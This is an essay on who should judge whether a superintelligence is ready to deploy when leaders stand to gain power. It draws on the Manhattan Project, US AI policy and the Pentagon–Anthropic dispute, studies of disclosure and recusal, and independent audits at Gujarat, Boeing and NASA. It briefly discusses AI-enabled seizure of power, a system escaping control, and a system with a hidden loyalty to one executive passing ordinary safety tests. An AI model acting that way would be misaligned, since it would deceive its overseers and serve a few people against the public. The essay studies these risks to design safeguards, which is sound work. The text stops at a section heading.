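Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed, and Oppenheimer testified that they never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

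By then the government had other reasons to continue. Japan was still fighting, and ending that war quickly could save a great many lives. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Many of the scientists had thought the race with Germany justified the hurry, but Leslie Groves, the general in charge, also had Russia in mind. He told the 1954 hearing that within about two weeks of taking over in 1942 he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

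In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 colleagues signed a petition to Truman. They asked him not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Szilárd sent it through official channels. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy on 24 July, and Groves held it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. Truman was still abroad and apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Even if he had, he could have ignored it, because the scientists could advise him but had no stop authority, the power to block a deployment.

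The Manhattan Project is an imperfect comparison for superintelligence. Physicists could use known laws to put an upper limit on the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody can do a similar calculation for whether a superintelligence will pursue the right goals. A bomb also does nothing until people deliver it, and it gave Truman little extra power over Americans. Voters gave his opponents control of Congress in 1946, and the Supreme Court struck down his seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952. The project shows how secrecy, sunk costs and a political timetable can affect a government's judgement, but it can't show how a president would behave if success might free him from courts and elections.

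### The American government in late 2026

Trump has rejected calls from AI company leaders to slow down. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). He also wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins" and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. It was his third such rejection in three days (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

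Trump's policy argument is that slowing down could give Chinese firms an advantage and that existing law can deal with people who misuse AI. His vice president, JD Vance, also raised the companies' conflict of interest, and The New Republic quotes him comparing their requests for regulation to "a Trojan horse". That suspicion is reasonable, but Trump's alternative makes the president the main restraint on a technology from which a president could gain more than anyone.

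In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Its first stated aim is to keep America ahead, and Khaleej Times reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that being first would also make the risks easier to deal with. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and will review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and the companies. But its leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports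 to the president and his chief of staff. If it ever advised on whether a system was ready, its advice would go to the president, who would have the most to gain.

The Justice Department set up its own task force soon afterwards. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a group that will coordinate AI prosecutions and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force has asked federal prosecutors to notify it before they bring charges in cases involving AI. This gives one group a role in both enforcing the law and promoting innovation, though it may simply be sensible coordination.

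### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest evidence about the government's own use of AI comes from its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025, and that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the court petition in which Anthropic gives this account. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

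Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not cover a contractor honestly and openly enforcing its restrictions.

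Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions that the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. An army has good reason to avoid a system that may obey its supplier in a crisis. Forethought has the same worry about hidden loyalties, although Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

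Nothing in the public record suggests that the Pentagon wanted Claude to help it seize power, and it asked only for lawful uses. Still, the two limits it refused to accept were on domestic surveillance and on weapons that need no soldiers, and both capabilities could make a ruler less dependent on other people. The executive would also decide what counted as lawful before the courts did. If a government seeks fewer limits on its own use of AI, somebody else needs to check its judgement that a more powerful system is ready.

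Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The courts can examine the executive's conduct here, but more than eight months after the Pentagon acted, they had not settled whether its action was legal.

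### China already reviews models before release

China's government has claimed more control over deployment. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state if their public services could influence opinion or mobilise people. This lets an official body with no shares in the company block a release, which is roughly what many Western critics of the industry want.

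But the same rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. The review protects the ruling party as well as the public, so a model could fail because it was dangerous or because its output was disloyal to the party. The rules also exempt systems not offered to the public in China, so they would not cover a superintelligence used only inside a ministry or an army. China has no competitive national elections and no courts independent of the party, so it has no equivalent of Judge Lin to rule against the reviewers.

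China's military stake may be partly defensive. Katzke and Futerman describe Chinese strategists' interest in keeping both sides vulnerable to nuclear retaliation, a balance that an American superintelligence could end. That gives Beijing an incentive to agree to mutual limits if it could verify them, and to speed up its own development otherwise.

### Companies, one country or an alliance?

Belfield compares three ways to develop advanced AI: by private companies, by one national government, or by an American-led alliance of governments and companies. The table shows how he ranks them on seven properties.

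| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These are one researcher's judgements, which he offers as a contribution to an open debate. He ranks the national project last on misuse, which includes using AI to undermine democracy, but ahead of companies on safety. Anyone choosing between a national project and companies has to decide whether misuse or poor safety is the greater danger.

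The best argument for private companies is that none of them has an army. While the government stays outside the project, it can arrest a chief executive who tries to seize power, and rival companies can supply it with the means to resist him. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher if a single project leads, and advises governments to avoid centralising development unless they must do so to reduce other risks. The weakness of this arrangement is that the most optimistic company may deploy first.

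A national project would replace several competing decision-makers with one, who would not need to rush. The unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of how much this might help. With four leaders who each had a private stake of 0.5, the chance that at least one wrongly deployed a harmful system was 77 per cent. With a single leader who had the same stake, it was 31 per cent. But if that leader's stake rose to about 1.74, three and a half times as large, the chance would return to 77 per cent. A president who would control the system, the army and the police could easily have that much more to gain than a chief executive, who would not control the police and could still be arrested.

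The best argument for an alliance is that its members would not all gain from the same person's power. If three governments, each with a stake of 0.5, all had to approve deployment, they would wrongly deploy the harmful system only about 3 per cent of the time. They would also block a good system about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for one government. These figures assume that the three governments make independent errors. If they all relied on the same American test report, the second and third approvals would add very little protection.

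An ally's approval can also become a formality. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented on 4 July 1945, before the Trinity test, and Churchill later wrote that there had never been a moment's discussion about whether to use the bomb. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation. Britain had contributed important scientists, but the factories and the bombs were American. Belfield compares his proposed alliance to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners that contribute more get earlier access, so the United States would probably dominate that alliance too.

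A stake in power would therefore be least likely to bias the readiness judgement in an allied project, but only if the partners had their own testers and a practical way to stop deployment. Belfield mentions chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it, and something similar might work for deployment. Without such controls, an American-led alliance would be much like a national project. Of the two simpler options, several companies under a government that does not own the system seem less likely to lead to a seizure of power, while a national project seems less likely to lead to a domestic race. The companies' advantage is smaller if the government can already make them do what it wants.

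## Can disclosure or recusal protect the decision?

Whichever institution judges whether a superintelligence is ready to deploy, somebody in it will probably gain if the answer is yes. Professions that cannot get rid of such conflicts usually rely on disclosure or recusal. Disclosure tells other people about the conflict but leaves the conflicted person in place, while recusal takes that person out of the decision.

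### When advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure is meant to let people discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people discount it enough. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. In the experiment, 147 students played one of two roles in a game about jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely, and sent the estimators a suggested value.

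Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one group the estimator was shown a note in bold type disclosing this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
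| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration and raised their advice by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but by less than an extra $2.50. Their errors grew and their earnings fell by about a fifth, although the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

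People tend to undervalue a jar of coins, so inflated advice in the first experiment was often closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly distrusted it could end up further away. The team therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Conflicted advisers exaggerated by $31,351 when they did not disclose their incentive and by $51,562 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. Estimators who received the disclosure discounted the advice significantly more, but they still earned over a third less than those who did not.

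In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) identify two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is strategic exaggeration, where an adviser inflates her advice because she expects the listener to discount it. The other is moral licensing, where she feels freer to exaggerate because the listener knows about the conflict.

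### Why listeners may still comply

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In one of several experiments reviewed in *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), people chose between two lotteries, and their advisers gained if they picked the one worth less than half as much. When advisers kept the conflict secret, 52 per cent of people picked the worse lottery. When advisers disclosed it, 81 per cent did, although they trusted the advice less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, suggest that people felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interest. People also dislike refusing advice when that would imply the adviser is biased.

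Small changes in procedure removed much of this pressure. When a third party disclosed the conflict, 52 per cent complied, compared with 84 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. When people could change their minds after the adviser had left, compliance dropped from 88 to 50 per cent. A company director who has heard the chief executive admit how much she would gain may likewise find it awkward to vote against her. Somebody else should tell the directors about her stake, and they should vote without her in the room.

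Disclosing a bias can even increase trust. In one study, about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon explain two treatments for prostate cancer. Among those who heard him say he was biased towards surgery, 74 per cent chose it, compared with 65 per cent of those who did not. The admission seems to have made him sound more expert. Altman's remark about the "ring of power" could similarly reassure people, whether or not he meant it to.

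### When disclosure helps

The conflicted advisers in the coin and house experiments could not refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first repeated that situation with a grid of dots, and found that advisers exaggerated the number of filled dots by 92 with disclosure and 29 without. They then let other advisers choose between a conflicted payment scheme and an honest one. The conflicted scheme was chosen by 63 per cent of advisers who could keep their choice secret, but only 33 per cent of those who would have to disclose it, and the second group's listeners made more accurate estimates as a result. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers think the norm is to put clients first, and increase it where they think the norm is to look after themselves.

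In experiments by Koch and Schmidt and by Church and Kuang, disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback or could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results apply widely, because the advisers knew that the right answer lay within a narrow range. Any advice outside that range was a deliberate lie, which feedback could expose. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection applies well to judging whether a superintelligence is ready to deploy. Ambiguous safety tests allow a wide range of conclusions, and a leader who has persuaded herself that the system is ready is not lying. Feedback on whether she was right would come after deployment.

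Disclosure may change little even when it goes to plan. In a field trial, the Cleveland Clinic wrote to patients before their appointments if their doctor had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. In a survey afterwards, 57 per cent knew about the conflict, but they trusted their doctors as much as the control group did and missed no more appointments. Sah suggests that finding another doctor is hard when you are ill. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, think disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but people can't switch to a different decision-maker after a superintelligence has been deployed.

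Disclosure also depends on the listener making the decision, but a chief executive with authority to deploy makes it herself. In the earlier example, her private prize lowered her deployment threshold from 0.90 to 0.75, and disclosing the prize publicly would leave it at 0.75. Most people could guess that she would gain power even if she didn't disclose it.

Outsiders can't guess who will be able to give the system orders, who can use it without monitoring, or who has been promised a job afterwards. Disclosing this could help a board or regulator with the power to say no. Disclosure would be most useful early, while leaders can still turn down an arrangement they would be embarrassed to publish, as the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's study did.

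### How courts and expert panels use recusal

American federal judges must step aside when someone might reasonably question their impartiality, so nobody has to prove actual bias. But the judge usually rules on her own recusal. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) gives two of the usual justifications: bringing in a second judge takes time, and the first one knows the case better. A higher court can review her ruling but tends to defer to it. If she withdraws, another judge takes over. Supreme Court justices also rule on their own recusal, but nobody can review their decisions, and nobody replaces a justice who withdraws.

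*Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009, concerned a judge who owed his seat partly to someone with a stake in the case. A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton, a rival coal operator, and his companies. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court, which was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined. Benjamin refused to recuse himself and joined a three-to-two majority that threw out the award.

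The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Benjamin should have withdrawn, because the circumstances, viewed objectively, created a serious risk of bias. It did not find that he was actually biased. The National Academies also treat conflicts in medicine as a matter of risk. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the standard was hopelessly vague and listed 40 questions it left open, including how much spending was too much. When the West Virginia court heard the case again without Benjamin, Massey still won. So Benjamin may well have been sincere, but the losing side had no good way of knowing that while he was on the case.

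The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists to advise on new drugs. Members with a financial interest in a drug normally can't take part, but the agency can grant a waiver if its need for their expertise outweighs the conflict. The agency, rather than the member, rules on the conflict, and it can bring in a temporary replacement. *Conflicts of interest in healthcare* (McCartney, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains that such exceptions are tempting because conflicted people often have valuable knowledge and skills.

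Two studies looked at how FDA advisers with conflicts of interest voted. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that excluding these advisers would not have reversed the result of any meeting they analysed, though some kinds of conflict were weakly linked to how members voted. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined 15 years of votes. Members with no financial ties voted for the company's drug about 52 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for members tied only to that company and about 84 per cent for those who sat on its advisory boards. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. Companies may choose advisers who already like their drugs, so money need not explain the whole difference.

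### Could a chief executive or president step aside?

Almost any recusal rule would cover a chief executive who stands to gain control of a superintelligence. The reasoning in *Caperton* would also cast doubt on directors she had chosen. But if she ruled on her own recusal, as judges do, the bias blind spot suggests that she would often see no problem. It is better to have someone else decide, as the FDA does.

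A president is harder to deal with, because the main American conflict-of-interest law for executive officials does not apply to him. He could hand his powers to the vice president under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, as presidents have done before going under anaesthetic. But he would have to declare in a letter that he was unable to do his job, nobody could force him to do this over a conflict of interest, and he could take his powers back with a second letter.

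If the leader steps aside, the deputy who takes over may own shares in the company or hope for a high position under the new arrangements. If her prize is a quarter of the leader's, so that B = 0.5, her threshold is 9/10.5, or about 0.86, which is much closer to the public's 0.90 than to the leader's 0.75. But she still has to work for the leader afterwards. If she would lose 1 by refusing to deploy, through dismissal or reduced influence, her threshold falls to 8/10.5, or about 0.76. That is nearly the same as the leader's, so recusal achieves almost nothing. Leaving a committee, as Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in 2024, does not remove this pressure if the same person still runs the company.

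The leader may also have chosen the tests, the testers and the staff who write the summary. Suppose the replacement is disinterested and requires a 0.90 probability of success, but the report she receives overstates the odds of success by a factor of two. She will then deploy once a fair reading of the evidence puts the probability at 0.82. That is a big improvement on the leader, who would deploy at 0.60 given a report with the same bias, but still well short of what the public should want. To close the rest of the gap, the leader would have to give up control over the testing as well as the final decision.

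If the chief executive recuses herself, losing her expertise is probably less serious than it sounds. The researchers who built and tested the system know the most about how it behaves, and they can give evidence without her. She may know more about rivals, finances and talks with governments. That knowledge matters if the argument for deploying is that a rival is close, but the rival's progress is also what she has the strongest reason to exaggerate.

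The hardest problem for recusal seems to be that a replacement may acquire the same power. When a judge steps aside because she owns shares in a company, the next judge doesn't inherit the shares. But if a vice president becomes acting president and approves the system, he commands it from that moment. He could gain as much personally as the president would have, and his threshold for approval could be as low. If the person who stepped aside would still control the system, the replacement doesn't gain that power, but that person has a strong reason to pressure the replacement. Recusal works only if the person who decides won't control the system and the person who will control it can't punish the decision-maker for refusing.

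### If everyone has a stake

A leader might reply that nobody is disinterested, since a superintelligence would affect everyone. The law has a rule for similar situations. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) explains that a judge may hear a case despite a conflict if virtually every other available judge has the same conflict and nobody could otherwise hear the case.

The best-known example is *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges sued over cancelled pay rises. Every federal judge who might hear the case had a financial interest in it, including the Supreme Court justices, who decided it anyway. They ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute and against them on the other two.

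The rule would not help a leader much. It applies only when nobody else can decide and all the available judges have the same disqualifying interest, and someone who hopes for a cure has a very different interest from a leader who expects to run the country. Vermeule doubts that the rule is justified even for judges' salaries, because if only a biased court can hear a case, perhaps no court should hear it. By the same reasoning, if every available decision-maker would gain power from deployment, that may be a reason to wait. Waiting would be riskier if a rival were close behind, but the leader shouldn't be the only person judging how close the rival is.

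### The case against impartiality

An old maxim holds that no one should be judge in their own cause. Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, calls it a misleading half-truth. American law departs from it constantly. Members of Congress vote on their own salaries, and many agencies investigate, prosecute and judge the same cases. Often nobody impartial is available, because whoever has the last word must also rule on their own power. Trying to create an impartial body may not help. Arizona set up an independent commission to draw its electoral districts, but in 2011 the governor and state senate removed its chair.

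Even when impartiality is possible, Vermeule argues, its drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. People with a stake in a decision have the strongest incentive to learn about it. An institution that can't decide its own affairs may become dependent on the one that decides for it. Self-interest can also motivate officials to act when action is needed. Alexander Hamilton made a related argument about delay when he defended the president's power to pardon rebels: "The loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal." People who want to deploy before a rival make much the same argument.

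Vermeule therefore thinks lawmakers should weigh impartiality against these other goods and look for substitute protections. At the Constitutional Convention, for example, James Wilson accepted that a treasonous president might pardon his accomplices, because Congress could still impeach him. I think the best reply is that Vermeule's method gives a different answer for superintelligence. Wilson's protection works only if Congress can still remove the president after he abuses his power. Voters can likewise remove legislators who pay themselves too much. But once a leader has taken control through a superintelligence, or the system has escaped everyone's control, nobody may be able to remove the president or the legislators.

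One of Vermeule's own examples supports this reply. Players in the early rounds of local tennis tournaments call their own lines because referees are expensive. This works fairly well while each player can retaliate for a bad call, but the calls become more self-serving as the match nears its end. Deploying a superintelligence could be like the end of the match, with no later chance for others to retaliate. A leader who would gain so much also doesn't need self-interest to spur her into action, since the worry is that she will act too soon.

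Part of Vermeule's argument still holds, because removing one conflicted person can hand the decision to another. A government with the power to disqualify company leaders could use it to install people it preferred, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that more than a theoretical worry. Vermeule's point about expertise also counts against a rule that would silence the people who know most.

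### Taking away the vote but keeping the evidence

Partial recusal is meant to keep the expertise of the person with the most to gain, who gives evidence and answers questions but does not vote. Each house of Congress does something similar when it decides whether to expel one of its own members. By convention the member concerned doesn't vote, and expulsion needs a two-thirds majority.

The earlier model of mistaken approvals gives a rough idea of how much recusal helps. Suppose three people vote by majority on a system with a true value of −1, and their errors are independent. If two have no private stake and the third has a stake of 1.74, they wrongly approve it about 23 per cent of the time. Replacing the third with someone disinterested reduces this to about 7 per cent. If the other two and the replacement each have a stake of 0.5, the risk falls from about 42 to 23 per cent. The real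 benefit would probably be smaller in both cases, because all three voters would hear the same persuasive evidence from the leader and might make the same mistake.

Sah's experiments suggest how to limit that influence. The leader could submit her evidence in writing, with a statement of her stake written by someone else, then answer questions and leave before the discussion. The others could vote by secret ballot and be protected from dismissal afterwards. They should also hear from researchers she did not select.

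The leader could still keep the power to veto deployment. If she would gain enormously from deployment but thinks the system is not ready, her opinion deserves extra weight because it goes against her interest. For a sovereign that would take power away from her, the rule should be reversed, so that her support counts but her objection alone cannot block it.

A company could write these rules into its constitution, and a court might enforce them. A president could promise to follow them, but as commander-in-chief he could still order the armed forces to deploy the system after losing the vote.

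## When does independent sign-off work?

Recusal takes the decision away from the person with the most to gain, but somebody else has to make it. Under independent sign-off, deployment needs the approval of a reviewer who does not gain from it and does not answer to those who do. The strongest field evidence on what keeps such a reviewer honest comes from a two-year randomised trial with 473 polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

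### How Gujarat got more honest audits

Since 1996 a court scheme had required such plants to submit an outside audit of their pollution every year. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that could cost 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

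To find out how wrong the reports were, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements at plants still under this system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, and most of their readings fell just below it. But 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

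The trial randomly selected about half the plants for a new audit system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

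False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new rules, so the trial did not simply attract more honest people. Pollution fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, though a few very dirty plants in the comparison group explain part of this difference. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it often did so, or threatened to, when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

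The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because it introduced them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If a fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, lenient auditors will get more work. If plants can't choose but nobody re-measures the pollution, an auditor can keep the larger fee and invent the readings as before. An AI company that adopted only one part, such as a shared fund for evaluators, should not expect the same result.

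Engineers can re-measure a chimney's emissions and get close to the right answer, but nobody can measure a superintelligence's readiness that way. The nearest substitute may be an idea that Duflo and colleagues take from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An oversight body could hide a fault in a less capable system, give the system to reviewers, and see who reports the fault. This would test the reviewers' diligence and honesty, but only on the kinds of fault that somebody already knows how to plant.

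Gujarat's auditors also seem to have been cheating, whereas the bias in the laboratory studies of auditors was largely sincere. Paying the mock prosecutors and defence lawyers to be accurate did not correct their bias, so a sincerely optimistic safety team may need to be checked by a second team that has never had a reason to favour deployment.

### Drug trials, Boeing and NASA

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, and the company's own trial team should not know either. A data monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results for each group as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial, though the company can reject that recommendation. The company usually appoints and pays the board's members, but they should have no other stake in the drug, and a separate statistician prepares their figures.

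It rarely seems wise for a company to overrule the board that monitors safety in its drug trial. In December 2006 the board overseeing a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug made by Pfizer, found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group, and advised stopping the trial. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, and its chief executive had praised it to investors two days earlier, but the company stopped the trial at once. A company that continues a trial against such advice has to explain itself to regulators and ethics committees, and to the courts if more patients die.

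Another case shows why it helps if a board can report to someone other than the company. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79 per cent effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring board, which a government institute had convened, told both the company and the institute that this figure might rest on outdated data. The institute published the concern, and within days AstraZeneca lowered the figure to 76 per cent.

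The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying their aircraft. Under a programme the agency created in 2005, Boeing selected and paid its own employees to do this review on the agency's behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX jets crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software relying on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

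The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, finds that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA raised important problems inside the company but did not keep the agency adequately informed. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of them voiced worries inside Boeing in 2016 without telling the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough in response. The FAA had already discovered representatives who were representing Boeing instead. A settlement that took effect in 2016 barred the two most senior people in the programme from advocating for the company, and Boeing paid $12 million.

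The FAA could overrule Boeing's representatives, but its own independence was also doubtful. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In an agency survey, 56 per cent of certification staff thought outside influence was excessive and affected safety. Divided loyalty was also a problem outside Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee describes an engineer who had to prepare General Electric engines to pass tests that he or she also ran for the FAA.

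Delegation does not always end in disaster. The House investigators examined only one manufacturer's programme, and flying had become much safer in the two decades before the crashes. Congress kept delegation after the crashes but required the FAA to approve the people a company selects.

NASA's case began with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in February 2003. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and managers did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended a technical authority separate from the shuttle programme. The journalist Warwick quoted a board member as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to the text reproduced by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could waive technical standards. It would also decide what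 counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each launch was ready. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

Independent sign-off may not last if the programme under review funds it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that in the early 1960s the human spaceflight programme funded a reliability office at NASA, which had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963.

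NASA created the separate authority, and it soon faced a disagreement. Before the shuttle Discovery launched in July 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against flying because foam could still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, but that doesn't settle whether Griffin was right to take the risk. The officials could accept his decision partly because the crew would probably have survived a failure, even if the shuttle was lost. Humanity would have no similar refuge if a superintelligence failed.

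| | Drug-trial board | Boeing's representatives | NASA's technical authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the reviewers? | Usually the company, sometimes a public funder | Boeing | NASA's leadership |
| Who paid them? | The company or funder | Boeing | NASA, outside the shuttle programme |
| Who informed them? | A separate statistician with the results for each group | Colleagues at Boeing | Shuttle engineers, plus their own analysis |
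| Who could overrule them? | The company, with regulators watching | Managers at Boeing and the FAA | NASA's administrator |

### What makes a reviewer independent?

The developer should not choose its reviewers. Evidence from Gujarat suggests drawing them by lot from a qualified pool, so that nobody can build a career on being lenient. Someone other than the developer should pay them, and the amount should be the same whether they approve or object. Drug companies pay their monitoring boards, but the members usually have careers in hospitals and universities and do not depend on this income. But few people have the skills to examine a superintelligence, and many of those who do will have worked for an AI developer or will hope to.

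Reviewers also need access to evidence that the developer has not filtered. Boeing's representatives knew things that the FAA did not, so even an impartial FAA official could have approved the aircraft. Reviewers of a superintelligence should be able to run their own tests, read the original records and question staff in private. They also need to know who can give the system orders and what behavior its training rewarded, because a system with a hidden loyalty to one executive might pass every ordinary safety test.

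Access to the developer's material is of little use to reviewers who don't have time to read it. If deployment may go ahead unless they object within two weeks, the developer gains by giving them more than they can read. Silence should therefore count as a refusal, although this lets a slow reviewer delay a good system.

Reviewers' power to stop a project matters more here than in a drug trial. An advisory role was enough for Pfizer's board because the company expected to face regulators and courts the following year, but a leader who gains control through a superintelligence may not expect to face either. The system should be unable to get real authority until the reviewers release something it needs, such as a digital key, and the leader must not be able to dismiss them for refusing. Fixed terms for reviewers help, as does a ban on working for the developer afterwards.

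Even people who meet all these conditions can persuade themselves that an ambiguous result is favourable, so they should decide what counts as a pass before they see any results. In a drug trial, for example, checking the accumulating data five times, each time at the usual 5 per cent false-positive standard, raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 14 per cent. Researchers therefore set in advance how often the board will check the data and how strong the evidence must be each time, with a much stricter standard for the early checks.

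An AI company that tests many versions of a system, or runs many tests on one version, has a similar problem if it can report only the best result. The remedy is to write down the tests, the pass marks and the number of attempts beforehand. But nobody can list every way a superintelligence might fail, and the 737 MAX illustrates the risk of relying on a list. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the regulations, and the House investigators took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. Reviewers should therefore be able to reject a system that passes every test, but not to approve a system that fails one.

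### A stop that someone has tested

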